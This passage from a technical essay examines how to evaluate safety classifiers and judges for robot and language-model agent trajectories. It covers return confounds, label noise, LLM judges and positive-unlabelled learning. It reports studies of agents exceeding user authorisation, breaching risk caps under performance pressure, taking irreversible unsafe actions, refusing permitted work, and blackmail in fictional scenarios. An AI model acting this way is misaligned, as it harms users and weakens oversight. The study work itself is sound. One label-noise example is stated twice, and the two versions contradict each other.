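| PointCircle1 | −0.93 | −0.95 | +0.89 | −0.59 |
| PointCircle2 | −0.70 | −0.90 | +0.84 | +0.24 |

Since a higher score means safer, the first column should be strongly negative. The third column, with its sign flipped, gives a baseline that needs no classifier, which is the correlation with cost if trajectories with lower return were simply ranked as safer. On HalfCheetah this baseline is −0.35, far weaker than the classifier score's −0.90. On PointCircle1 it is −0.89, close to the score's −0.93, and on PointCircle2 it is −0.84, stronger than the score's −0.70.

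The last column is a *partial correlation*, which measures how closely score and cost agree once we take out what return explains. Write $g$ for the score, $c$ for the cost and $r$ for the return. Then

$$\rho_{gc\cdot r}=\frac{\rho_{gc}-\rho_{gr}\,\rho_{cr}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{gr}^2)(1-\rho_{cr}^2)}}.$$

This is the same as predicting the ranks of score and cost from the rank of return with a straight line, and then correlating the two sets of prediction errors. For HalfCheetah and PointCircle1 it gives

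$$\frac{-0.90-(-0.31)(0.35)}{\sqrt{(1-0.31^2)(1-0.35^2)}}\approx-0.89,\qquad \frac{-0.93-(-0.95)(0.89)}{\sqrt{(1-0.95^2)(1-0.89^2)}}\approx-0.59.$$

On HalfCheetah, return therefore explains almost none of the agreement between score and cost. PointCircle1's raw correlation is slightly stronger than HalfCheetah's, but much of it disappears once return is held fixed. On Walker2d and Hopper, scores are slightly higher for high-return runs, although those runs tend to have higher costs, and holding return fixed makes the correlation stronger. The sign flips only on PointCircle2, where runs with higher safety scores tend to have higher costs than other runs with similar returns.

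These partial correlations are approximate. Haroon and Fleming averaged the coefficients that involve the score over several training runs, and calculating a partial correlation from those averages does not give the average of the runs' partial correlations. Rounding also matters when return is strongly correlated with both score and cost, because the denominator is then small. Rounding alone could put the value for PointCircle1 anywhere between −0.53 and −0.65, and the value for PointCircle2 anywhere between +0.17 and +0.31.

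### How much link with return to expect

Where safe behaviour reduces reward, a good safety score should correlate with return. The Circle tasks reward a robot for driving round a circle that extends beyond the permitted area, so the runs with the highest return also tend to break the rules the most. Even a perfect score, which ranked every run by its true cost, would have a correlation of −0.89 with return on PointCircle1. A score uncorrelated with return could have a correlation with cost of at most $\sqrt{1-0.89^2}$, or 0.46, in size.

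Holding return fixed can also remove real information about safety. If speed produces both the reward and the violations, a score that detects speed is detecting real danger, but the partial correlation leaves out most of that relationship. The drop from −0.93 to −0.59 on PointCircle1 therefore does not show that a third of the score's apparent ability to detect danger was false.

Haroon and Fleming argue that where cost and return are positively correlated, any score that tracks safety must be negatively correlated with return. Across their tasks, the correlation between score and return does get stronger as the correlation between cost and return increases (Pearson's coefficient 0.72). If the score's errors were unrelated to return, its correlation with return on each task would be about $\rho_{gc}\times\rho_{cr}$. This predicts −0.32 for HalfCheetah, where the actual value is −0.31, but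 −0.26 for PointGoal1, where the actual value is −0.79. On all ten navigation tasks the correlation is more negative than predicted, so their argument explains only part of it.

The rest may have an innocent explanation. A robot that drives quickly between hazards takes more risks than its total cost shows, because the cost includes only violations that occurred. On PointGoal1, the score does respond to motion as well as position. But it would also respond to motion if the classifier had learned to prefer robots that hardly move, and these correlations are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

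### Choosing by return, or at random

A more direct test is to replace the score with a simpler rule. Haroon and Fleming selected trajectories at random, by highest return and by lowest return, always taking as many as were truly safe, and cloned a policy from each selection. These are the average costs of the policies on five of the tasks, with the totals for all fifteen in the last row:

| Task (budget) | Random | Highest return | Lowest return | Learned score |
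|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (20) | 84 | 105 | 109 | 3 |
| Swimmer (20) | 108 | 93 | 1 | 34 |
| CarGoal1 (25) | 20 | 36 | 9 | 10 |
| PointGoal1 (25) | 37 | 38 | 20 | 11 |
| PointCircle2 (25) | 215 | 246 | 71 | 89 |
| Safe on, of fifteen tasks | 1 | 0 | 8 | at least 11 |

(The learned score also had an average cost of about 20 on Hopper, right at the budget.)

Selecting trajectories at random tests whether training on fewer trajectories is enough to make a policy safer. The resulting policy was unsafe on fourteen of the fifteen tasks. The exception was CarGoal1, where a clone of the whole pool also stayed within the cost budget. Selecting the trajectories with the highest return tests whether the score works by picking competent runs, as a success classifier would. The resulting policy was unsafe on all fifteen tasks and had a higher cost than the random-selection policy on twelve.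 On these tasks, a filter for success would therefore be a poor safety filter, and usually worse than no filter.

Selecting runs by lowest return tests whether the learned score only picks out failures. On HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Hopper, this rule produced costs between 48 and 189 against a budget of 20, so picking failures cannot explain the score's results there. But the rule was safe on eight tasks. On CarGoal1 it did about as well as the learned score, with a cost of 9 and a return of 9.7, compared with 10 and 9.4, so the experiment gives no evidence that the score does more than find low-return runs on that task. On PointGoal1 the rule gave almost twice the cost of the learned score, even though the score is closely tied to return there.

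This last comparison is harder to interpret than the other two, because low-return runs are often erratic and policies copy them badly. On HalfCheetah, the runs with the lowest returns had an average cost of 40, compared with 115 for the whole pool, yet the policy cloned from them had a cost of 109. Comparing the fraction of unsafe runs in each selection would show more directly whether the lowest-return rule or the score is the better classifier.

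A policy can also have a low cost while failing to do the task. On Swimmer, the policy trained on the lowest returns had a cost of 1, but its return was only 4, compared with 122 for the learned score. The learned score had a similar problem on DroneRun, one of the five tasks that Haroon and Fleming held back. Filtering reduced the cost to zero, but the return was 42, compared with 383 for a clone of the whole pool. They acknowledge that their method cannot detect when this happens.

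### Task completion and safety in software agents

Several benchmarks for language-model agents now score task completion and safety separately. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports results for 11 models on 201 office-style tasks. The agents reached the user's goal in 89.2% of runs, went beyond what the user had authorised in 15.2%, and did both in 11.4%. Unauthorised actions were more common in failed runs (about 35%) than in successful ones (13%).

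On these figures, a safety classifier that accepted every run that reached its goal would have a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.87. That precision is only slightly higher than the share of all runs that were safe (84.8%), and the Matthews coefficient is 0.19, which is low. Most of the unsafe successes came from 45 tasks with ambiguous instructions, on which agents often acted when they should have asked. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs were unsafe.

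Violations are found in a much larger share of completed tasks on other benchmarks, partly because those benchmarks define violations more broadly. In *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), three web agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average but only 15.0% without breaking a policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a breach. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined three models' recorded successes on a customer-service benchmark and found violations in 27% to 78% of them. Its definition of a violation is much broader than safety and includes misquoting a policy or leaving a customer's question unanswered. Completion is an even weaker sign of safety when attackers plant harmful instructions. In *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 66% of all runs were both complete and unsafe.

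Pressure to perform can cause violations by itself, as speed does for the robots. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) gave eight models financial tasks, such as managing a portfolio under a cap on risky holdings. None of the models exceeded the cap when a user asked them outright to do so, but two exceeded the cap in 92% and 94% of cases when given only a return target. Such pressure does not make violations inevitable, however. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) puts 12 models under similar pressure and reports violation rates from 0.0% to 62.8%.

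In many agent tasks, an agent can behave safely without losing any reward. A safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible, and the task required none of them. If a safety classifier for logs like these consistently rated failed runs as safer, a trade-off between safety and reward would not explain those ratings, although it did for PointCircle1.

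### Runs in which nothing happens

An agent that does nothing causes no harm, and benchmarks score such runs differently. *BARC-Bench* (2026) counts a run as passed if the agent stops to ask the user for a decision before doing anything unsafe, so an agent that always asked first would have a perfect score. Ling and colleagues exclude runs without an action from the violation rate and report them separately, so that agent would have no violation rate. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) has a category for agents that refuse permitted work and concludes that no single ranking describes the safety of its thirteen models well.

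These choices matter because weak agents often fail to act. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tests phone-use agents at moments when they could take a safe action or an unsafe one, and records separately the cases where they do neither. General phone-use skill correlated at 0.906 with how often an agent took either action. A second analysis counted requests for the user's help as safe. In that analysis, skill correlated at 0.873 with how often an agent took either action, but at only 0.192 with how often it chose safely when it did act. On 102 harder cases, three strong agents took neither action 37% to 44% of the time and chose safely in 82% to 89% of the rest. An agent at the midpoint of both ranges would take the unsafe action in about 9% of all cases, compared with about 15% if it always acted.

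*SafeVLA-Bench* checks whether inaction makes robots look safer by counting the safe failures in which the robot never pressed on anything. There were none in 70 of the 81 combinations of robot policy and task set, and they made up at most 7.2% of safe failures in the other 11, so inaction did not noticeably inflate the safety results.

*OSGuard* (2026) controls for ability by taking computer tasks that an agent can already complete and adding a hazard to each, such as a file that the agent might overwrite. The agent completed 62.2% of these tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. A guardrail cut unsafe completions to 33.3%, but safe completions stayed at 62.2% because the remaining 4.4% of runs stopped. Measuring only the unsafe rate would show an improvement but miss that the agent completed no more tasks safely.

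### Do safety benchmarks rank models by ability?

The same question arises when researchers compare whole models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each model's scores on twelve ability tests into one number and correlated it with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. They worried that a developer could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety.

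Among chat models, the rank correlation between test scores and ability varied widely. It was 0.82 for a test of everyday moral knowledge and 0.81 for a test of common misconceptions, but −0.67 for a test of whether models avoid repeating the user's preferred answer, where more capable models tended to do worse. The choice of metric also mattered. On the same set of questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.955 for the Brier score and 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

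Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied this kind of test to four agent-safety benchmarks with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model labels stored agent logs as safe or unsafe, as a safety classifier does. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless logs that a model recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16. More knowledgeable models therefore seem to catch more unsafe logs but not to raise many fewer false alarms. A classifier needs some ability to see what went wrong in a log, so this link with ability is not a flaw.

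Mistaking inability for safety is more of a problem in AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes and so counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, and was one of the least knowledgeable models in the comparison. Inability can't fully explain this score, because Mistral-Nemo was slightly less knowledgeable and scored only 0.35.

Wang and colleagues also used partial correlation to hold general knowledge fixed. None of the three benchmarks that most models completed correlated significantly with success on a separate set of customer-service tasks, and the largest coefficient was 0.23 in absolute value. But with about 20 models, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so a moderate correlation remains possible. More knowledgeable models at first seemed worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional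 scenarios, but the correlation weakened from −0.44 over 21 models to −0.16 over 40.

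## How far can the ground-truth labels be trusted?

Every measure so far counts a disagreement between the classifier and the label as the classifier's mistake. But sometimes the label is wrong, or the trajectory is so close to the boundary between safe and unsafe that either label is defensible. How much this matters depends largely on where the labels come from.

### Where labels come from

A simulator's cost function gives the cleanest labels because it counts violations by a fixed rule. The labels always match the stated definition of safety, even if that definition is poor. Haroon and Fleming take all their labels from the benchmark's own cost function, so that labelling mistakes cannot affect their results. As a result, they have no evidence from human labellers.

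Even with exact costs, evaluators need a rule for turning them into labels. Gong and colleagues label a segment of a simulator run safe if its cost stays within a budget proportional to its length. If the budget is 20 over 1,000 steps, a 50-step segment may cost at most 1. When every segment passes, the whole run passes too, but a run with ten violations close together can be within budget overall and still contain an unsafe segment.

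Gong and colleagues had no cost function for their highway-driving tasks, so they asked people to judge safety and task completion instead. They collected the two judgements in separate rounds, in shuffled order, so that one would not influence the other. This is a sensible precaution because people easily confuse success with safety.

Labels for software agents often come from several sources. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses fixed checks where a tool call or file change is enough to decide the label, and a language model where the label depends on interpreting the request. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) trains on labels from a classifier model, human annotators, programmed security checks and attackers that the researchers planted. A single recall figure over such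 a mixture is hard to interpret because each source makes different mistakes.

### The budget boundary

The cutoff that labels a cost of 25 safe and a cost of 26 fully unsafe is partly a convention. Haroon and Fleming took their budgets of 20 and 25 from the earlier methods they compare with.

Suppose classifier A's selection of 100 trajectories stays the same while we change the budget. Of the safe trajectories, 20 that it accepted and 10 that it rejected have costs between 21 and 25. Of the unsafe ones, 10 that it accepted and 40 that it rejected have costs between 26 and 30.

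| Budget | Safe in the pool | Safe accepted | Unsafe accepted | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 25 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 150 | 80 | 20 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Precision rises from 0.50 to 0.80 although the classifier has not changed. Recall drops at a budget of 30 because A had rejected most of the trajectories that became safe. Only the rank correlation with true cost stays the same.

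One remedy is to report the measures at several budgets. Gong and colleagues do something similar for policies, testing them at three cost limits per task, as their benchmark recommends. Human labels also have a boundary between safe and unsafe, but nobody can see where it lies, and it may differ between annotators.

### Circular labels

Many driving datasets do not record collisions, so researchers infer them by drawing a box around each vehicle and checking whether two boxes overlap. In *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) evaluate a risk score called FutureRisk against recorded collisions in the DeepAccident dataset and against overlap labels in Bench2Drive, which does not come with recorded collisions. They warn that evaluation against the overlap labels is circular for any method derived from the same test, and they mark such results in their tables.

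These are the ROC areas for three learned scores:

| Score | Recorded collisions (DeepAccident) | Overlap test (Bench2Drive) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier score based on time to collision | 0.662 | 0.990 (marked circular) |
| GSSM, trained on ordinary driving | 0.567 | 0.817 |
| FutureRisk | 0.793 | 0.827 |

The earlier score takes the time to collision as its input, and the overlap test defines the label from the same quantity, so the score's 0.990 mainly reflects this shared input. Its performance is mediocre when it is tested against recorded collisions.

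FutureRisk's 0.827 is not marked this way, but Luo and colleagues trained FutureRisk to approximate a target that they computed from the overlap test. It has therefore partly learned the rule that produced Bench2Drive's labels. This circularity is milder because FutureRisk is not given the test's result when it scores a trajectory. Bench2Drive may also simply be easier than the other dataset, since GSSM, whose training did not involve the test, improved even more on it, which cut FutureRisk's lead over GSSM from 0.23 to 0.01. Luo and colleagues say that they base their claims about collisions on the recorded labels, which is the right choice.

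The overlap test is also a poor substitute for recorded collisions. On DeepAccident its ROC area, which for a yes-or-no test equals the balanced accuracy, is only 0.646. It found an overlap in 286 (4.3%) of the 6,630 driving windows that the dataset records as collision-free. Together, these figures imply that it detected only about a third of the recorded collisions. It can miss a brief contact because it compares positions frame by frame. In one recorded collision it found no overlap in any of 41 frames. The test also gave opposite results for two paths 2 centimetres apart when Luo and colleagues shifted a colliding car's path sideways in small steps.

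### When annotators disagree

People can judge behaviour that no formula covers, but they do not all judge it alike. The share of cases on which two annotators agree is misleading when one class is rare, because they would often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned the same number of "safe" and "unsafe" labels as before, but at random. Full agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

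In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving conversations, two language models judged the safety of 2,000 trajectories and disagreed on only 47 (97.6% raw agreement, kappa 0.87). These figures imply that the rarer class made up about a tenth of the trajectories, and that when at least one judge put a trajectory in that class, both did so only about 79% of the time.

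Kappa depends on the share of the pool that is safe, so values from different pools are hard to compare. Suppose two annotators each mislabel 5% of trajectories at random. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the pool is safe, but 0.61 if a tenth is. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports kappas of 0.71 and 0.74 between language-model judges and people on a balanced sample of 80 examples. With the same error rates, the values would be lower in a pool that was mostly safe or mostly unsafe. Agreement also doesn't establish that a label is correct, since annotators can make the same mistake.

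*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies threats in unusual driving scenes. Annotators compared a computer-planned path with the path an expert driver took, and judged whether the plan added a threat. Three researchers on the project agreed on 79.31% of scenes, with a Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two annotators) of 0.7145. Two annotators from outside the project were less consistent. Two of the three researchers also produced noisier labels at first, and improved after the team added more examples to the instructions. Some of the agreement therefore comes from training annotators to follow a particular, rather strict convention.

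Sun and colleagues then trained language models to predict these labels. Two models reached accuracies of 79% and 83%, on different test sets. In a separate comparison, a model with 2 billion parameters and one with 4 billion both scored 0.72. When the team removed the scenes on which annotators disagreed, the smaller model scored 0.929 and the larger one 1.000. The test sets in this comparison were probably tiny, because the scores are consistent with 25 scenes before the removal and 14 after it. A model that is right 85% of the time would get all 14 right about one time in ten.

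Sun and colleagues conclude that much of the original error came from ambiguous labels, and that the models had learned the main rule. This is a reasonable conclusion, because when three trained people split two to one on a scene, three others might have split the opposite way. Even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on some of these scenes.

But the disputed scenes are probably also the hard ones. In two of Sun and colleagues' examples, the plan drifted left, once towards traffic cones and once onto the double yellow lines. Some annotators either missed the drift because they had not used the magnifier or thought it too small to matter. Sun and colleagues say that both plans added a threat, so these scenes had a right answer. A safety classifier needs to catch small drifts towards obstacles.

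Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because a model would do badly on the removed scenes under either one. Adding more annotators, or having each disputed scene reviewed again more slowly, could distinguish between them. Until then, anyone using an unfiltered pool should expect a figure closer to 0.72 than to 1.000.

Papers that drop disputed cases can at least report how many they dropped, so that readers can work out how much this could have changed the results. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 128 of 160 agent trajectories, and GPT-5.4 matched them on 109 of the 128, or 85%. If each of the other 32 also has a right answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy on all 160 could be from 68%, if it got all 32 wrong, to 88%, if it got them all right. *LPS-Bench* (2026) dropped only 6 of 216 trajectories, and the same calculation gives a range of 94%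 to 96% for its judge.

### What random label errors do

Suppose 5% of the labels in our pool of 100 safe and 900 unsafe trajectories flip at random. Five safe trajectories are now labeled "unsafe" and 45 unsafe ones "safe", so 140 trajectories in total are labeled safe.

Suppose a pool has 100 safe and 900 unsafe trajectories, and 5% of the labels in each class are wrong. Then 95 safe trajectories and 45 unsafe ones are labeled "safe". A perfect classifier selects the 100 that are truly safe, so its measured precision is 0.95, but its measured recall is only 95/140, or 0.68. Recall falls further because the unsafe class is nine times as large, so even a small error rate produces many wrong "safe" labels. If only 10 of the 1,000 trajectories were safe, the perfect classifier's measured recall would be 0.16.

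| | True recall | True precision | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Classifier A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Copy of the faulty labels | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The classifier in the last row reproduces the labels, including their mistakes. It scores higher than the perfect classifier on both measures, although almost a third of what it selects is unsafe. A similar result can occur whenever a classifier learns from the same flawed source that supplies the test labels.

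### Correcting for known error rates

If we know how often the labels are wrong, we can undo the damage. Let $q_1$ be the fraction of truly safe trajectories with the correct label, and $q_0$ the same fraction for unsafe ones. Take any group of $n$ trajectories, of which $m$ have the label "safe". If $T$ of them are truly safe, we expect $q_1T$ correct "safe" labels and $(1-q_0)(n-T)$ wrong ones. Setting the sum equal to $m$ and solving gives

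$$T=\frac{m-n(1-q_0)}{q_1+q_0-1}.$$

For the whole pool, this is (140 − 50)/0.9 = 100 safe trajectories. Classifier A selected 100 trajectories, 68 of them labeled "safe", so $T$ is (68 − 5)/0.9 = 70. Dividing 70 by the 100 safe trajectories in the pool and by the 100 selected trajectories recovers A's true recall and precision, respectively, both 0.70.

Medical researchers have long used this correction for diagnostic tests. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) checked it in simulations. The corrected values were close to the true ones when the test and the labels made errors independently, even if the labels were less accurate than the test.

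The correction failed when the classifier's errors were not independent of the labeller's. All 140 trajectories selected by the copy of the faulty labels have the label "safe", and the formula estimates that 148 are truly safe, which gives an impossible precision of 1.06. Such dependence is likely whenever the classifier and the labeller work from the same incomplete record and miss the same violation.

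The correction can also give impossible values when less than 10% or more than 90% of cases are positive. If our pool had only 10 safe trajectories, we would expect 59 "safe" labels and subtract 50. But the number of wrong labels varies by about 7 by chance, so the estimate of 10 could easily come out as 2 or 18, or even below zero.

Impossible values can also occur in balanced data. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives the same correction and works through an example with 110 patients, about half of them ill. With $q_1=0.75$ and $q_0=0.90$, the formula gives a true negative rate of 33/32.5, or 1.02, which Sherwin reports as 1.00. A rate above 1 is a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

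The error rates usually have to be estimated from a sample that people have checked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this for language-model judges and applies the same formula. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when $q_1+q_0-1$ is small, and that reusing the rates for a new model assumes they stay the same. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a judge's results cannot be corrected if it reports no failures. There may have been none, or the judge may have missed them, and only human labels can settle which.

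### Language models as judges

Language models now label many agent logs because people can read only a small share of them. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes from Singapore, the United Kingdom, Japan and elsewhere tested two models as judges on logs in nine languages. One judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of logs, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient, although both were stricter than people on Mandarin logs. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Annotators failed them for starting, but some judges passed them because they had not finished. The annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other about whether a log showed harm.

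Other comparisons found closer agreement. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety verdicts on 269 of 300 everyday conversations with text and images. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which examines coding agents, found that agreement depended on the kind of question. Judges agreed strongly with people on concrete checks, such as which files an agent read, but did worse when they had to follow a long log from start to end and decide whether the agent had kept to its instructions.

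An agreement rate also does not show whether a judge is strict or lenient. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a human annotator on 855 responses from agents with memory. The judge missed only 2 of 177 unsafe responses, but it also flagged 112 of 678 safe ones. With safe as the positive class, its precision is 99.6% and its recall is 83%. A training set of only the responses it labelled safe would contain almost no unsafe behaviour but would lose a sixth of the safe data. A lenient judge with the same agreement rate would let much more unsafe behaviour into the training set.

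Judges can also confuse safety with completing the task. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), voice agents sometimes correctly passed a risky request to a human colleague. The judges sometimes gave credit for this and sometimes marked it down as an unfinished task. On telephone-company tasks, human annotators gave safety scores several times as high as the judges did.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, avoids relying on human verdicts by adding known errors to correct runs. The study takes 193 correct runs of agents that work with medical records and makes 416 faulty copies, each with a single error such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Ghafouri then measures how much more often each judge flags a faulty copy than the correct original. This difference equals $q_1+q_0-1$, the denominator of the correction.

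Six judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones, so no correction could have made their labels usable. When they saw the whole run, including the replies from the records system, they flagged 6% of the correct runs, and the share of faulty runs they flagged was 75 percentage points higher. Seeing the agent's reasoning as well did not help overall. Ghafouri also read the explanations behind 40 "safe" verdicts. In nine of them, the judge had noticed that a reported value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway. If one run in a hundred were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be right.

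The benchmark's own grader did worse on one type of error, passing all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. If that grader supplied the labels, a classifier that correctly flagged those runs would be scored as wrong. However, the mistakes that agents make unprompted may be subtler than inserted errors or come several at a time.

Some researchers try to improve the labels by combining judges. *AgentDoG* (2026) takes a majority vote of four language models and sends ties to people. Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. In Ghafouri's study, combining all six judges raised the difference only from 0.81 for the best single judge to 0.85.

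Adding a different kind of check, a rule-based program, helped more. A majority of the judges caught 87% of the faulty runs and the program caught 71%, but together they caught 97%. The program caught every skipped laboratory check but none of the wrong medical codes, all of which were caught by a majority of the judges. The program could not raise false alarms on the correct runs, because Ghafouri had kept only those that passed it.

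## How can the measures be estimated when the pool has no labels?

Developers often have only the unlabelled pool and a small set of trajectories from one known class, safe or unsafe. *Positive-unlabelled learning* is the study of how to train and test classifiers on data like this. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the field and gives medical diagnosis as a typical application. A patient's record lists the diseases that doctors have found, but the patient may also have diseases that haven't been diagnosed.

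### What the known examples reveal

If the known examples are safe, the fraction of them that the classifier accepts is an estimate of its recall. If they are unsafe, the fraction accepted is an estimate of its false positive rate. In both cases the examples must be ones that the classifier did not see in training. The fraction of the pool that the classifier selects, $s$, needs no labels at all. With $\alpha$ for the safe share, as before,

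$$s=\alpha\cdot\text{recall}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{false positive rate},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\alpha\cdot\text{recall}}{s}.$$

Classifier A selects 100 of 1,000 trajectories, so $s=0.10$. If its recall, estimated from known safe examples, is 0.70, then its precision is $7\alpha$, which still depends on the unknown fraction $\alpha$ of the pool that is safe. Precision is 0.70 if a tenth of the pool is safe, but 0.35 if a twentieth is.

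Known unsafe examples also leave precision undetermined, but they put a floor under it. Combining the two equations gives

$$\text{precision}=1-\frac{(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{false positive rate}}{s}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\text{false positive rate}}{s}.$$

A's false positive rate is 0.033, so its precision is at least 0.67 whatever share of the pool is safe. The true value, 0.70, is only slightly higher because most of the pool is unsafe. However, establishing a useful floor requires many known unsafe examples. Suppose a classifier that selects a tenth of the pool is tested on 50 known unsafe trajectories and rejects them all. Its false positive rate could still be as high as 5.8% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which puts the floor on its precision at only 0.42.

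With examples of both classes, we can solve for the safe share:

$$\alpha=\frac{s-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{recall}-\text{false positive rate}}.$$

For A this is (0.10 − 0.033)/(0.70 − 0.033), or 0.10, and its precision follows.

### The Lee and Liu criterion

Known safe examples are enough to compare the precision of two classifiers on the same pool, even if the safe share $\alpha$ is unknown. Recall divided by $s$, the share of the pool that the classifier labels safe, equals precision divided by $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is the same for both classifiers. Recall divided by $s$ is 7 for A and 4.5 for C, so A's precision is 1.56 times C's.

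Lee and Liu (2003), in *Learning with Positive and Unlabeled Examples Using Weighted Logistic Regression*, turned this into a single score. Multiplying the ratio by recall gives

$$\frac{\text{recall}^2}{s}=\frac{\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\alpha}.$$

The left side can be estimated using only known safe examples and the pool. The right side is precision times recall, multiplied by a constant that does not affect which classifier scores higher. Lee and Liu used the score to choose their classifier's settings for text retrieval. In the table below, J is a new classifier that selects 200 trajectories, including all 100 safe ones.

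| | Fraction selected | Recall | Recall² ÷ fraction selected | Precision × recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 4.9 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.90 | 4.05 | 0.405 | 0.60 |
| J | 0.20 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Accept everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The criterion ranks A above C, as F1 does. A perfect classifier would score $1/\alpha$, which is 10 here, but a developer who doesn't know $\alpha$ cannot tell how close 4.9 is to a perfect score.

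J scores slightly higher than A, although half of what J selects is unsafe. Like F1, the product weights precision and recall equally, but other weights can be derived with the same algebra. For example, recall³ divided by $s^2$ is proportional to precision² times recall, and gives 34 for A, 25 for J and 18 for C.

Squaring an estimate also magnifies its errors. If A and C are the same scorer at two thresholds and the developer has 50 known safe trajectories, C will get the higher score by chance about one time in eight. With roughly 170 known safe trajectories, the gap between their scores would be about twice its standard error.

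### Are the known examples a random draw?

Everything so far assumes that the known examples are typical of their class. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) assumes that the labelled examples are a random sample of all the positive ones. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) applies this assumption to robots. The demonstrations come from an expert who never enters a forbidden state, and the paper assumes that every safe state is equally likely to appear in a demonstration, however awkward or unusual it is.

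In practice, labeled positives are rarely a random sample of all positives. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that people may label the examples that are easiest to obtain or most obviously positive. Bekker and Davis, in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), call the assumption of completely random selection very strong and propose a weaker one.

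Known examples can be far from a random sample. For OSIL, Burnwal and colleagues took the 50 known unsafe trajectories from high-return runs whose total cost was in the top 30%. This suits their aim of training a model on clear examples of what to avoid. But a test on trajectories chosen the same way would overstate the classifier's performance, because the worst runs are the easiest to recognise.

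Suppose A accepts 3 of the 300 highest-cost trajectories in our pool and 27 of the other 600 unsafe ones. Its actual false positive rate is 30/900, or 3.3%, but a test on known unsafe trajectories from the top 30% by cost would give a rate of 1%. The floor on precision would then be 1 − 0.01/0.10, or 0.90, when the true precision is 0.70. This error is dangerous because it overstates precision, and collecting more trajectories of the same kind would not reduce it.

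Known safe examples can mislead in the same way. If somebody picked the most obviously safe runs, A might accept 90% of them and C 95%. The Lee and Liu criterion would then be 8.1 for A and 4.5 for C, which greatly exaggerates A's lead. A strict classifier gains more from easy examples because it rejects more of the hard ones.

Later work tries to avoid the assumption. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) notes that existing corrections either need an estimate of each positive example's chance of being labelled or make overly restrictive assumptions about how examples were labelled. These chances are hard to estimate for crash recordings because nobody knows how many similar crashes went unrecorded.

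Peng and Billard reconsidered the assumption in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024). They say it could be unrealistic because it requires the expert and the robot's policy to visit the safe states in similar proportions. Their new method first computes the average distance from each unlabelled state to the nearest few demonstrated states, and treats the state as reliably unsafe if that distance exceeds a cutoff. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the demonstrated states and the reliably unsafe ones.

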